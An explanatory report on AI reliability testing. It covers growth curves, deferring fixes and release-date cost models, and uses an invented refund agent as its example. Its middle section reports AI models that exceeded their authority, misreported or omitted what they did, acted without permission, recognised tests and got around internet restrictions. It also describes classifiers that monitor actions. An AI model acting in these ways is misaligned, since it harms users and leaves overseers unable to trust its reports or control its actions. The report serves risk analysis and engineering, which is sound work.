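The handbook's worked example is just as sensitive. The system has to demonstrate an MTBF of 65 hours with 80 per cent confidence in a final test under operational conditions. To have a reasonable chance of passing, it needs a true MTBF of 81 hours in that test. Operational conditions are expected to bring out new failure modes and lower the MTBF by 10 per cent, so the goal for the end of development is 90 hours. The planned MTBF starts at 25 hours and rises to 42, 73 and then 90, with a jump after each of three corrective action periods. For a fix to be ready for one of these periods, the failure mode has to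 appear at least four months before the period begins.

With a management strategy of 0.95 and a fix effectiveness of 0.80, the growth potential in this example is 104 hours. The goal of 90 hours is 86 per cent of that, which breaks the handbook's rule of thumb. To reach the goal, testing would have to find modes that account for 95 per cent of the B-mode intensity. If the fixes were only as effective as the historical average, the growth potential would be 75 hours and the system could never reach the goal.

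The Pentagon's test office gives a more modest example, a plan for an aircraft it calls Dakota. The plan aims to address at least 80 per cent of the initial failure intensity, with an average fix effectiveness of 70 per cent. It has two corrective action periods, with about nine B-mode failures expected before the first and five more before the second. Most of the fixes arrive in two large software releases, one before a 100-hour trial with users and the other before the final 300-hour operational test. In that final test, the aircraft must demonstrate an MTBF of 17 hours with 80 per cent confidence.

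The test office calculates that an aircraft with a true MTBF of 26 hours has a 73 per cent chance of passing. Assuming that failures arrive at random gives the same figure. To show an MTBF of 17 hours with 80 per cent confidence, the aircraft may have no more than 13 failures in 300 hours. An aircraft with a true MTBF of 17 hours would pass only about 16 per cent of the time. The programme therefore has to aim about 50 per cent above its requirement and still accept a 27 per cent chance of failing the test.

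Dakota's growth potential is about 2.3 times its initial MTBF, so it can reach 26 hours only if its initial MTBF is above 11.4 hours. With only fourteen failures expected, a little bad luck in which failure modes appear could also make it miss the goal. A developer that has to prove its system's reliability to a customer or regulator should work backwards in the same way, from the final test to the reliability goal and then to the reliability needed at the start.

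### What the National Research Council thought of these models

The National Research Council's two main concerns about reliability growth models were that time on test is often a poor predictor of reliability and that the models usually leave out test conditions. PM2 avoids one drawback of power-law planning, which is that the estimate of risk depends heavily on the length of the first test phase. But the panel warned against applying any of these models without checking whether their assumptions suit the system. It suggested, as an extreme case, that someone who knew the usual tests for a class of system could sketch a suitable planning curve by eye.

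The panel still considered it reasonable to require every programme to have a growth curve and revise it regularly. A curve helps managers set the test budget and interim targets, and it gives an early check on whether the design is good enough. If results fall far below the curve, managers have a reason to review the whole programme. The panel said that the first test had too often produced many more failures than planned, sometimes more than were planned for the entire programme. The invented plan expects five failures in the first 500 tasks. If there were 20, the initial MTBF would be about 25 and the growth potential about 89, so the developer would know almost at once that its goal was unrealistic. Results that match the curve are less informative, because the tests may be easier than real use.

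Where the assumptions remain in doubt, the National Research Council recommends checking whether important decisions would change under a different model. The invented plan does badly on this check. Ellner and Herbert describe a wider family of curves in which the undiscovered share of the B-mode intensity is

$$\frac{1}{(1+ct)^{n}}$$

and PM2 is the case where n is 1. Choosing c so that all the curves start to fall at the same rate gives the following results for the invented agent.

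| n | B-modes found in 2,000 tasks | Tasks needed to reach an MTBF of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.0 | 5,800 |
| 1 (PM2) | 12.5 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 13.2 | 35,000 |

After 2,000 tasks, the developer could not tell from the number of modes found which curve was right, yet the longest estimate is six times the shortest. Which curve is right depends on how many rare failure modes the system has, and testing has triggered few of those. A developer can still use PM2 to see that 2,000 tasks are too few, since that is true on all three curves, but it shouldn't promise a customer that 10,000 will be enough. The panel's advice to keep money in reserve in case the plan proves optimistic applies to test time as well.

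### Where the numbers could come from for an AI system

The National Research Council suggests estimating a new defence system's initial reliability by combining estimates for components used in earlier systems. An AI developer can do this for the ordinary software around a language model, such as the order lookup and payment system, but not for the model itself, because it has no separate parts with known failure rates.

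Benchmark scores may overstate an agent's initial MTBF. An agent that succeeds on 99 per cent of benchmark tasks appears to have an MTBF of 100 tasks, but Rabanser and colleagues argue that well-publicised failures of deployed agents show a gap between average benchmark performance and reliable operation. One of their examples is the Microsoft chatbot known internally as Sydney. Microsoft shortened the chatbot's conversations after it misbehaved, and Rabanser and colleagues see this as an implicit admission that it became less reliable in long exchanges. An initial MTBF measured on short, tidy requests could be too high for the same reason.

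The better source is a trial on a sample of real requests, repeated for each new model. The trial has to be fairly large. If the invented agent fails 10 times in 1,000 tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its MTBF runs from 54 to 208 tasks. Its growth potential could then range from 194 to about 745 tasks, so the developer still wouldn't know whether 250 tasks was achievable.

The developer should estimate fix effectiveness from its own records, kept separately for each type of fix. A hard limit in the payment software may stop almost every overpayment above a certain amount, while a new sentence in the agent's instructions may help with only some phrasings of a request. The historical average of 0.70 comes from military systems of 1990 or earlier and is little help in estimating either. PM2 also assumes that fixes never create new failure modes, which is hard to defend when the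 fix is to retrain the model. A developer could allow for this by using a lower d, but the curve would still not account for any fix that made the agent worse overall.

The discovery parameter is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on how reviewers group failures. Suppose the developer holds back all fixes during the first 2,000 tasks and sees 18 failures from B-modes. A reviewer who sorts them into 12 modes gets a b of roughly 0.0005 and concludes that fixing them all would bring the MTBF to about 156. Another who sorts them into six broader modes gets a b of about 0.0025 or more and concludes that the MTBF is about to reach 250. The second reviewer is right only if one fix works for all the failures in each broad group. Until the developer has tried some fixes, it should plan with the finer grouping, which gives the longer test.

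All of these estimates go out of date when the model changes. If the developer of the invented agent switches to a new model after 8,000 tasks, the payment limits and identity checks carry over, but the new model may fail in ways the old one didn't. The developer has to measure the initial MTBF again and restart the task count. Pan and colleagues propose growth models in which the estimated failure rate can depend on the model version and the collection of documents it draws on. This would let a developer use data from earlier versions without treating all versions as the same system. These growth models are still a direction for research, so a developer can't yet rely on them to shorten a test. For systems that modify themselves, Pan and colleagues would count every update the system keeps as a separate repair and test the system again after each one.

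### Errors that no fix removes

Many software reliability models assume that a program will approach perfect reliability if testing and fixing go on long enough. Hong and colleagues doubt that this holds for AI, because an algorithm may contain intrinsic errors that cannot be removed. They cite a 1990 model by Bastani and Chen that treats failures as two independent random processes, one with a failure rate that falls as developers make fixes and one with a constant failure rate.

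PM2 can include the fixed process as A-mode intensity, which lowers the management strategy. Managers normally choose which modes to leave alone, often because correcting them would cost too much, but here they have no choice. Suppose that three of the invented agent's initial 10 failures per 1,000 tasks come from intrinsic error. The management strategy is then at most 0.7, and with the same fix effectiveness the growth potential falls from 357 tasks to 227. No amount of testing would then reach the goal of 250, which is impossible whenever intrinsic error exceeds 2.5 failures per 1,000 tasks.

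This error is hard to measure in advance, and a flat failure rate is weak evidence of it. Zoox's flat disengagement rate was about seven times Waymo's, so Zoox had probably not reached a limit common to all self-driving cars, though the two companies may have driven in different conditions.

When the MTBF stays flat, the kind of failure that continues helps explain why. If new failure modes keep appearing, testing is still finding problems, and the fixes may be creating some of them. If the same few modes keep recurring after several different fixes, intrinsic error is a more likely explanation. In that case, the developer of the invented agent could send the affected requests to staff, which would contain the failures but leave the agent doing less of the work.

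## Decide which faults to fix before release and which can wait

A developer that reaches its deadline short of its reliability goal usually knows of more faults than it has time to fix. It has to choose which fixes go into the released version and which go into a later update, and work out how reliable the system will be until that update. Larry Crow, who developed the statistical model for Duane's line, published a model for this problem in 2004. The 2004 model separates the reliability demonstrated in testing from the reliability engineers expect after the remaining fixes.

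### A, BC and BD modes

Crow's extended model keeps the A-modes, which the developer will not fix, and divides the B-modes by when engineers fix them. In ReliaWiki's *Crow Extended*, part of ReliaSoft's online reference, BC-modes are corrected during the test and BD-modes after it ends.

Engineers have to estimate the effectiveness of a BD fix, because the test ends before they install it. ReliaWiki suggests starting with an effectiveness factor of 0.7, or using 0.4 or less to be cautious. The choice matters because a factor of 0.4 makes a failure mode 1.7 times rarer, while 0.7 makes it 3.3 times rarer and 0.9 makes it ten times rarer.

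Delayed fixes are often harder. According to ReliaWiki, engineers can usually correct manufacturing and operator errors immediately, but a design fault tends to need a root-cause analysis first. This is another reason to assume a lower effectiveness for delayed fixes.

### Projecting the benefit of delayed fixes

Suppose the developer delays every fix until the test ends. The system stays the same throughout, so its demonstrated failure intensity is the number of failures divided by the exposure. The projected intensity after the fixes is

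$$\hat r(T) = \frac{N_A}{T} + \sum_{i=1}^{M}(1-d_i)\frac{N_i}{T} + \bar d\,h(T)$$

Here T is the exposure in the test and N<sub>A</sub> is the number of failures from A-modes. Testing has found M separate B-modes. Mode i caused N<sub>i</sub> failures, and fixing it will remove a fraction d<sub>i</sub> of its intensity. d̄ is the average of those fractions, and h(T) is the rate at which new B-modes are appearing when the test ends.

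N<sub>A</sub>/T is the A-mode intensity, which doesn't change. The sum is the intensity left after the fixes in the modes that testing has found. Together, the two terms underestimate the failure rate, because a short test makes the modes it finds look more frequent than they are.

If a system has 100 B-modes, each of which causes a failure once in 1,000 hours on average, a 100-hour test will produce about ten failures, nearly all from different modes. Estimating the rate of each of those modes from its failure count gives one failure per 100 hours, ten times the true rate. If engineers then remove all ten modes completely, the system's estimated failure rate falls to zero. But about 90 modes remain, and the true failure rate has dropped by only about a tenth.

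The term h(T) is the rate at which testing discovers new modes. Each undiscovered mode adds its own intensity to this rate, so h(T) equals the combined intensity of all the modes testing has missed. On average, the failure counts already include this intensity, but the sum wrongly reduces it as if engineers had fixed those modes too. Adding d̄h(T) reverses that reduction.

Engineers used to leave this term out. According to the Department of Defense handbook, Crow developed his projection to replace a widely used adjustment procedure that included only the A-mode intensity and the sum.

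The same omission would badly mislead the developer of the invented agent. Under its growth plan, the developer should expect 2,000 test tasks without any fixes to produce two failures from A-modes and 18 from B-modes. With a fix effectiveness of 0.8, the A-modes contribute 1.0 failure per 1,000 tasks after the fixes and the sum over B-modes contributes 1.8. The total of 2.8 gives an MTBF of 357 tasks, which is the agent's growth potential. But half of the B-mode intensity, 4.5 failures per 1,000 tasks, comes from modes that testing hasn't found. The correction adds 0.8 times 4.5, or 3.6, which lowers the MTBF to the 156 tasks in the growth plan.

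### A 400-hour test with 42 failures

ReliaWiki and the Department of Defense handbook work through the same example. A system runs for 400 hours and fails 42 times, with ten failures from A-modes and 32 from 16 B-modes. Engineers delay all 16 fixes and rate their effectiveness from 0.46 to 0.92, averaging 0.72.

To find h(T), the analyst fits Crow's power law to the times at which the 16 modes first appeared. The exponent, corrected for the small sample, is 0.747. It is below 1, so new modes are arriving more slowly as the test goes on. Multiplying the exponent by 16 and dividing by 400 hours gives 0.030 new modes per hour, or one about every 33 hours.

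| Source of failures | Observed in 400 hours | Expected in another 400 hours after the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| A-modes | 10 | 10.0 |
| B-modes that testing found | 32 | 7.8 |
| Correction for B-modes not yet found | – | 8.6 |
| Total | 42 | 26.4 |
| MTBF (hours) | 9.5 | 15.1 |

The demonstrated MTBF is 9.5 hours and the projected MTBF is 15.1. Without the correction, the estimate would be 22.4 hours, which is the growth potential.

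The handbook generated these failures by computer simulation, so its estimates can be compared with the true values used in the simulation. The simulated system had 100 B-modes with a combined intensity of 0.1 failures per hour, an A-mode intensity of 0.02, and an average fix effectiveness of 0.7. About 48 failures would be expected in 400 hours, so by chance the test had slightly fewer than expected. The system's true growth potential was about 20 hours on average. An engineer who left out the correction would therefore have promised more than the system was likely to reach even with unlimited testing.

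The projection of 15.1 hours is uncertain. The handbook recommends 14.8, calculated from the exponent without the small-sample correction, because an unbiased estimate of an intensity does not give an unbiased MTBF. The number of modes that occurred exactly once provides another estimate of the failure intensity from undiscovered modes. There were six, which suggests 0.015 failures per hour, half of what the power law gives, and a projected MTBF of 18 hours. The projection depends just as much on the effectiveness ratings. With a cautious rating of 0.4 for every fix, it falls to 11.8 hours, only a quarter above the demonstrated MTBF.

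The handbook then adds 14 failures from BC-modes to the same test. The analyst fits a growth curve to all 56 failures to estimate the failure intensity at the end of the test. To get the projection, the analyst subtracts the BD-mode intensity and adds back the intensity that will remain after the delayed fixes, including the correction. The demonstrated MTBF, which already includes the benefit of the BC fixes, is 7.7 hours, and the projected MTBF after the delayed fixes is 10.8 hours.

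This calculation goes wrong if engineers sort the modes by when they appear. A team working to a deadline tends to fix the faults it finds early and put off the ones it finds late. The BD-modes will then all have first appeared late, so new modes will seem to arrive faster and faster even when the true rate is falling. The handbook warns that this makes the projection less accurate. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing which fixes to delay using a rule that ignores when the faults were found.

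### The MTBF that users meet

By the launch date, the invented agent has completed 2,000 test tasks. The B-modes found so far account for 4.5 of its initial 10 failures per 1,000 tasks. Suppose the developer has time before launch to install fixes for modes that cause only half of those 4.5 failures. Those fixes remove 1.8 failures per 1,000 tasks and leave 8.2, so the agent launches with an MTBF of 122 tasks. A later update removes another 1.8 and raises the MTBF to 156 tasks.

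The version customers get at launch has an MTBF of 122, and the developer should release it only if that is acceptable. The MTBF of 156 is for the updated version, which doesn't exist yet, so the developer should quote it only as a projection, along with the assumed effectiveness of the fixes and the date of the update.

Continuous Evaluation, ReliaWiki's version of the model for programmes with several test phases, builds this distinction into the calculation. It gives each delayed fix a nominal effectiveness, which is the engineers' estimate, and an actual effectiveness, which stays at zero until they install the fix. In one example, 12 modes still need fixes near the end of the test, and engineers install only five of those fixes when it ends. The average nominal effectiveness is 0.70, but the average actual effectiveness is 0.31.

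Some delayed fixes are never installed, because the engineers move on to other work or the fix proves harder than they expected. The failure modes are then effectively A-modes. If the developer of the invented agent never installs its delayed fixes, the growth potential falls from 357 tasks to 217, and the developer cannot reach the goal of 250 however long it tests. Each delayed fix therefore needs an owner and a date, and the developer should recalculate the plan if the date passes without the fix.

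### Choosing which fixes to delay

Crow's model is little help in choosing between fixes because, like MTBF, it leaves out severity. A rule for deferring fixes has to account for how severe and frequent the failures are, whether anyone can undo the harm, whether the developer can contain the fault, and how likely the later fix is to work.

Developers should first consider how severe a failure would be and whether its effects could be reversed. If a single failure could do grave, irreversible harm, the developer should fix the fault before release or block the uses that trigger it. A low failure rate is not enough to justify postponing the fix, particularly when the estimate comes from a short test. For example, if no such failure occurred in 2,000 test tasks, the developer could rule out only rates above about 1 in 670 with 95 per cent confidence.

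For reversible harm, frequency matters more. The developer can estimate the number of failures by multiplying the failure mode's rate by the number of tasks users will run before the update. A mode that occurred four times in 2,000 test tasks would cause about eight failures in the next 4,000. The developer should limit the expected failures for each severity class and the total from all delayed fixes. Without a limit on the total, it could approve a dozen delays that are each reasonable and release a system that fails too often.

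Delaying a fix can be acceptable if the failure can be contained without relying on the user to notice it. The developer also needs good reason to expect the fix to work. Engineers should be able to reproduce the failure and explain its cause, and ReliaWiki recommends testing a fix before assigning it an effectiveness factor. If they can't do this, the developer should assume the fix will have no effect and decide whether to release the system anyway.

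The following table applies the rule to four of the failure modes that testing might have found in the invented agent.

| Failure mode | Test failures | Harm | Containment | State of the fix | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a few dollars too little on discounted orders | 4 | Minor; the shop can pay the difference | Nightly check against the order records | Cause known, fix tested | Delay |
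| Refuses valid refunds on the last afternoon | 3 | Serious; the shop can reverse the decision | Staff review every refusal made that afternoon | Cause uncertain | Delay only while staff can keep up |
| Pays the wrong person | 1 | Grave; the money may be gone | Block every change of payee | Cause uncertain | Fix first, or release with the block |
| Reports a refund that it never made | 2 | Reversible if somebody notices | Compare its reports with payment records | Cause uncertain | Fix first |

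It is risky to delay fixing the false reports, because they can hide both the agent's other failures and the harm caused by the delay. The developer relies on these reports to decide whether the delayed faults are staying within their limits. Payment records would expose a missing refund, which is easy to correct, but the agent may also make false statements that no other system can check, such as claiming to have read a customer's whole complaint.

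### Containing a fault without correcting it

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) draws on incident response in cybersecurity to list ways of restricting an AI model after release. A developer can exclude certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove a capability or feature, forbid some uses, or shut the model down. The paper covers models that people use through a service the developer controls. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), other people can run their own copies and ignore most of these restrictions.

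OpenAI used several such restrictions when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the strongest of these capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* says the general release allowed defensive work such as secure code review but blocked the creation of exploits.

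OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more requests that could serve either defence or attack when they come from people it has flagged as potentially high risk. It uses classifiers, programs that check the model's activity, to stop actions that may be unauthorised. OpenAI acknowledges that these checks can also pause legitimate work, Fast Company Middle East reports.

These restrictions limit the use of a dangerous capability but leave it in the model. Containing an ordinary fault likewise leaves the fault in place. While staff review the invented agent's last-afternoon refusals, fewer customers lose a valid refund, but the agent makes as many wrong decisions as before. Fix effectiveness is still zero, and the failures will return at their old rate if the reviews stop. The developer should keep counting the decisions that staff overturn, because that count is the baseline for checking the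 eventual fix.

Containment can also fail. If reviewers catch nine in ten wrong refusals, one in ten still reaches a customer, and reviewers could catch fewer on a busy day. For grave failures, the developer of the invented agent should prefer a hard limit in the payment software, which works the same way however busy the reviewers are.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled in late September after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose its actions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release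 over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes carried on without asking permission and used external tools when this was unsafe.

By the deferral rule above, these faults were poor candidates for a later update. An agent that exceeds its authority may delete or send something that nobody can recover, and if it also misreports its work, the user may not find out in time to limit the damage. Restricting access would not have helped much either. OpenAI could contain GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability by refusing certain requests and users, but users could encounter the faults in GPT-6.1 while making ordinary requests.

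The fix was also uncertain, because training the model to stop and ask more often might bring back an older fault. According to Mint, GPT-6.1 had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised action. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI chose to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning, training that rewards good results, for use in later versions.

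OpenAI did not require a model to be free of these faults before release. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. In OpenAI's own tests, it had stayed within its authorised scope better than one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI evidently accepted some rate of failure, but Jain's published remarks do not give that rate. Outside pressure may also have influenced the decision. OpenAI had just paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions, and a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due that week.

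Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped GPT-6.1. According to the safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller companion, Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short, so the new release did not fully solve that problem. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 rather than GPT-6.1, it doesn't show how much the extra work achieved.

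OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. The blogger thezvi argues that similar scores may then hide a decline, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. This concern is reasonable, though we can't tell from the scores alone whether it happened. A developer should therefore have less confidence in a fix it has checked only with tests the model can recognise.

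Containment now depends partly on OpenAI's customers. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes suggested instructions for the model to check with the user before irreversible or destructive actions, and to stop and ask if the scope of a task changes substantially. These instructions work only if the business building on the model adds them and the model follows them. For irreversible actions, software that blocks them until a person approves is safer.

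### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Makers of medical devices in the United States can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve some later changes before the device goes on sale. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to accept these predetermined change control plans, and the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024. A change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission, but not if an FDA-authorised plan covers the change and the manufacturer follows the plan.

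The guidance calls for three documents. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. A modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update, and it sets the pass marks in advance. An impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes may affect one another.

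Suppose a manufacturer sells a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans, and the program raises too many false alarms with one make of scanner. The plan might allow retraining on more images from that scanner. The protocol could require that the retrained program raise fewer false alarms on a new set of scans and detect at least as large a share of strokes in every major patient group. If it misses more strokes, it fails the protocol, and the manufacturer is not allowed to install it under the plan.

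The law requires a device with such a plan to be safe and effective at launch, without any of the planned changes. By the same rule, the developer of the invented agent would judge the release at an MTBF of 122 tasks, regardless of how much the update is expected to improve it. The developer could also follow the FDA's method by writing down the test for each delayed fix before launch, when it has less reason to lower the pass mark.

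Such plans work best for faults the developer already knows about, because nobody can describe a fix for a fault that testing hasn't found. The FDA expects planned modifications to be specific enough for the manufacturer to test and verify them, so a plan can't give general permission to fix any fault found later. A manufacturer that discovers an unforeseen fault may therefore need a new review before installing a significant fix, and until then it has to contain the fault or withdraw the device.

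## Choose the release date and estimate what late fixes cost

Postponing a fix allows an earlier release but may make the fix more expensive, so a developer has to weigh the two when choosing a release date. Since 1980, software engineers have had a formula for calculating the day on which another day of testing would cost more than it saves. The result depends heavily on how much more a fix costs after release than before, and the evidence on that is poor.

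### How quickly testing finds faults

The formula uses a curve that two software researchers, Goel and Okumoto, published in 1979. A fault here is a defect in the code, and each one produces its own failure mode. Goel and Okumoto assumed that a program starts with a limited number of faults, a, and that testers find each remaining fault at the same rate, b per day. The expected number found by day t is then

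$$m(t) = a(1-e^{-bt})$$

Suppose the ordinary software around the invented agent, such as its order lookup and payment system, enters testing with 100 faults, and b is 0.05. Testers find about five faults on the first day. After 14 days they have found half of the faults and find new ones half as fast as on the first day.

The curve assumes that programmers remove each fault as soon as it causes a failure, and that each removal works, takes almost no time, and creates no new faults. Huang and Lyu (2005) list these generous assumptions in *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency*.

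Two of the data sets Huang and Lyu analyse show how many faults a test phase can miss. Testers of a large database program removed 328 faults in 19 weeks, but the total eventually reached 358. A team of nine programmers removed 136 faults from a command and control system in 21 weeks of testing, but the total had reached 188 after three and a half years, so testing had missed more than a quarter of the known faults.

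### The day when testing stops paying

Huang and Lyu credit Okumoto and Goel with the first release policy based on costs and benefits. As Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009) explain in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, the policy needs three costs. Fixing a fault costs c<sub>1</sub> before release and c<sub>2</sub> after it, and each day of testing costs c<sub>3</sub>. If the developer releases the software on day T and retires it on day L, the total cost is

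$$C(T) = c_1 m(T) + c_2\left[m(L)-m(T)\right] + c_3 T$$

One more day of testing finds about abe<sup>−bT</sup> faults. Finding them before release saves c<sub>2</sub> − c<sub>1</sub> on each. Testing is worth continuing until this daily saving falls to the daily cost:

$$ab\,e^{-bT}(c_2-c_1) = c_3$$

Solving for T gives the release date:

$$T = \frac{1}{b}\ln\frac{ab(c_2-c_1)}{c_3}$$

Suppose that a fix to the invented agent's software costs 1,000 dollars before release and a day of testing costs 2,000. If a fix costs 5,000 dollars after release, T is 46 days and 10 faults remain. If it costs 50,000, T is 96 days and on average 0.8 faults remain. The next table gives the total cost of four possible release dates.

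| Release day | Faults left | New faults found per day | Total cost if a late fix costs $5,000 | Total cost if a late fix costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5.0 | $500,000 | $5,000,000 |
| 20 | 37 | 1.8 | $287,000 | $1,943,000 |
| 46 | 10 | 0.5 | $232,000 | $683,000 |
| 96 | 0.8 | 0.04 | $295,000 | $332,000 |

A developer that is unsure of c<sub>2</sub> should favour the later date. If it assumes 5,000 dollars and the true figure is 50,000, it releases on day 46 and pays 351,000 dollars more than necessary, while the opposite mistake costs 63,000 dollars.

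The number of faults left on the best release date is

$$\frac{c_3}{b(c_2-c_1)}$$

which does not depend on a. If the software had started with 200 faults, the developer would test for another 14 days and still release it with 10.

The formula can also give a testing time of zero. This happens when even the first day of testing costs more than it saves, which in this example is when a late fix costs less than 1.4 times as much as an early one.

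### Adding a reliability floor and a deadline

The release date that costs least may leave the software too unreliable to use. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) therefore minimizes cost only over dates when the software meets a reliability requirement. The developer calculates the earliest date that meets the requirement and the date that costs least, then chooses the later one.

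Suppose the invented agent's software must produce no more than one new failure every ten days. The failure intensity is b times the number of faults left, so the developer can leave only two faults, and testing reaches that point on day 78. If each late fix costs 5,000 dollars, this requirement delays the release by 32 days and adds about 32,000 dollars to the total cost. If each late fix costs 50,000 dollars, the requirement has no effect, because the cheapest release date is already later than day 78.

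A deadline can force a release before the best date. Releasing on day 30 would leave 22 faults. It would cost 17,000 dollars more than releasing on the best date if each late fix costs 5,000 dollars, and 921,000 dollars more if each costs 50,000.

Most deadlines can be missed at a price, and Awasthi and Chaudhary note that this price can be included in c<sub>3</sub>. If the shop loses 10,000 dollars in holiday sales for each day after day 30, each extra day of testing after that date costs 12,000 dollars in total. The developer should then release on day 30 if late fixes cost 5,000 dollars, but miss the deadline and release on day 60 if they cost 50,000.

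If the product won't reach the reliability floor by the deadline, the developer has to cut features, restrict who can use it, or argue openly for a lower floor.

### Testing that continues after release

The 1980 formula assumes that testing stops on the day of release. A developer that can send out updates doesn't need to stop then, and *The Development, Testing, and Release of Software Systems in the Internet Age* (Roy and Bagchi, 2004) works out what it should do instead. After release, users find faults alongside the testers, though probably more slowly. The developer has to pay for a patch for each fault a user finds, and it loses some reputation and customers. But it also loses sales for each day it delays release.

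Roy and Bagchi prove that total cost is lowest when testing continues past the release date and ends when a fixed number of faults remains. The next table applies a simplified version of their model to the invented agent's software. It assumes that a late fix costs 5,000 dollars, each day before release costs 1,000 dollars in lost sales, and users find each remaining fault at a rate of 0.02 per day.

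| | Testing stops at release | Testing continues after release |
|---|---|---|
| Release day | 38 | 26 |
| Faults left at release | 15 | 27.5 |
| Last day of testing | 38 | 40 |
| Faults left when testing ends | 15 | 10 |
| Faults that users find in the end | 15 | 15 |
| Total cost | $274,000 | $266,000 |

The shop gets the software 12 days earlier and the total cost falls by about 3 per cent. The number of faults that users find stays the same, because the extra testing only makes up for the earlier release.

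*Postrelease Testing and Software Release Policy for Enterprise-Level Systems* (Jiang, Sarkar and Jacob, 2012) models software built for a single large customer. In that model, too, the cheapest policy is to release earlier, with more undetected bugs, and keep testing after release, but here the policy also reduces the expected number of failures in the field and makes the software more reliable throughout its life. Jiang and colleagues also find that a developer should release earlier if it is about to lose some of its testers.

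These gains depend on the developer continuing to test after release. If it releases on day 26 and then moves its testers to another product, users find all 27.5 remaining faults, and the total cost rises to about 288,000 dollars, more than under the old policy. A developer that justifies an early date by promising to test afterwards should therefore reserve the staff before it releases.

Patches also have to reach users. *The Attack of the Clones* studied how 8.4 million computers received patches for 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten Windows programs. It found that a computer may have several copies of the same faulty code, so its owner may patch one copy, believe the problem is solved and remain exposed through another. Hosted AI systems largely avoid this problem, unless customers can stay on an older version or run their own copies of the model.

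### Cheap patches and large markets

A software patch costs about the same to write for a hundred customers as for a million. In *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006), this gives a vendor with a larger market a reason to release earlier, with more bugs, and spend more on patches later. Market size doesn't affect the quality of physical goods this way, because a manufacturer has to repair each one separately.

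The same effect appears in the 1980 formula. If testing stops at release and the invented agent's market grows tenfold, each day of delay loses 10,000 dollars in sales instead of 1,000, while a late fix still costs 5,000. The best release date moves from day 38 to day 10, and the number of faults left at release rises from 15 to 60, with ten times as many customers to encounter them.

The calculation leaves out those customers' losses. Suppose each late fault also costs customers 4,000 dollars in the small market and 40,000 in the large one. If the developer counts these losses, its best release date in the large market is day 58, a week later than in the small one. Whether a large market justifies an earlier release therefore depends on whether the developer counts costs that grow with the number of users.

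Customers also lose when a useful product arrives late. In Arora and colleagues' model, a monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. An earlier version of the paper, *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003), adds a competitor. In that version, the firm whose product is worth more to customers enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its first release has more bugs, but customers gain from using it sooner and from better patching afterwards.

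*Patching the Cloud* (2015) studies software that the vendor runs on its own computers, which is also how most people use large AI models. In the paper's model, such a vendor makes the most profit by releasing earlier, with more defects, and patching a smaller share of them than a vendor whose customers run the software themselves, even though it bears more of the cost of defects. It may still leave fewer defects after patching than would be best for society.

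These are mathematical models of profit-seeking firms, so they are weak evidence of how any AI company behaves. But they show that a vendor may not delay release even if patches are cheap or it is responsible for running the software. They also suggest that delay can harm customers, though this is a weaker argument against waiting when the faults harm people who gain nothing from the product.

### How much more a late fix costs

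Everything so far depends on c<sub>2</sub>. Huang and Lyu say that it is usually about ten times c<sub>1</sub>, citing the American software engineer Barry Boehm. In his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, Boehm combined data from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. His chart showed that the cost of fixing a fault rose up to a hundredfold over a large project, but much less over a small one. *Optimal software release policies under increasing error correction cost* (1989) included this rise in the release formula by assuming that a correction becomes more expensive the longer testing or use continues.

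Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for the evidence behind the belief that problems are harder to fix the later they are addressed. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or his related work, and the original data are not available to check. One widely used comparison, in a 2004 report on NASA projects, cites nine sets of figures as studies of the cost of errors. Only Boehm's came from real project data. Several of the others were fictitious examples, and the steepest, a thousandfold increase, had no stated source.

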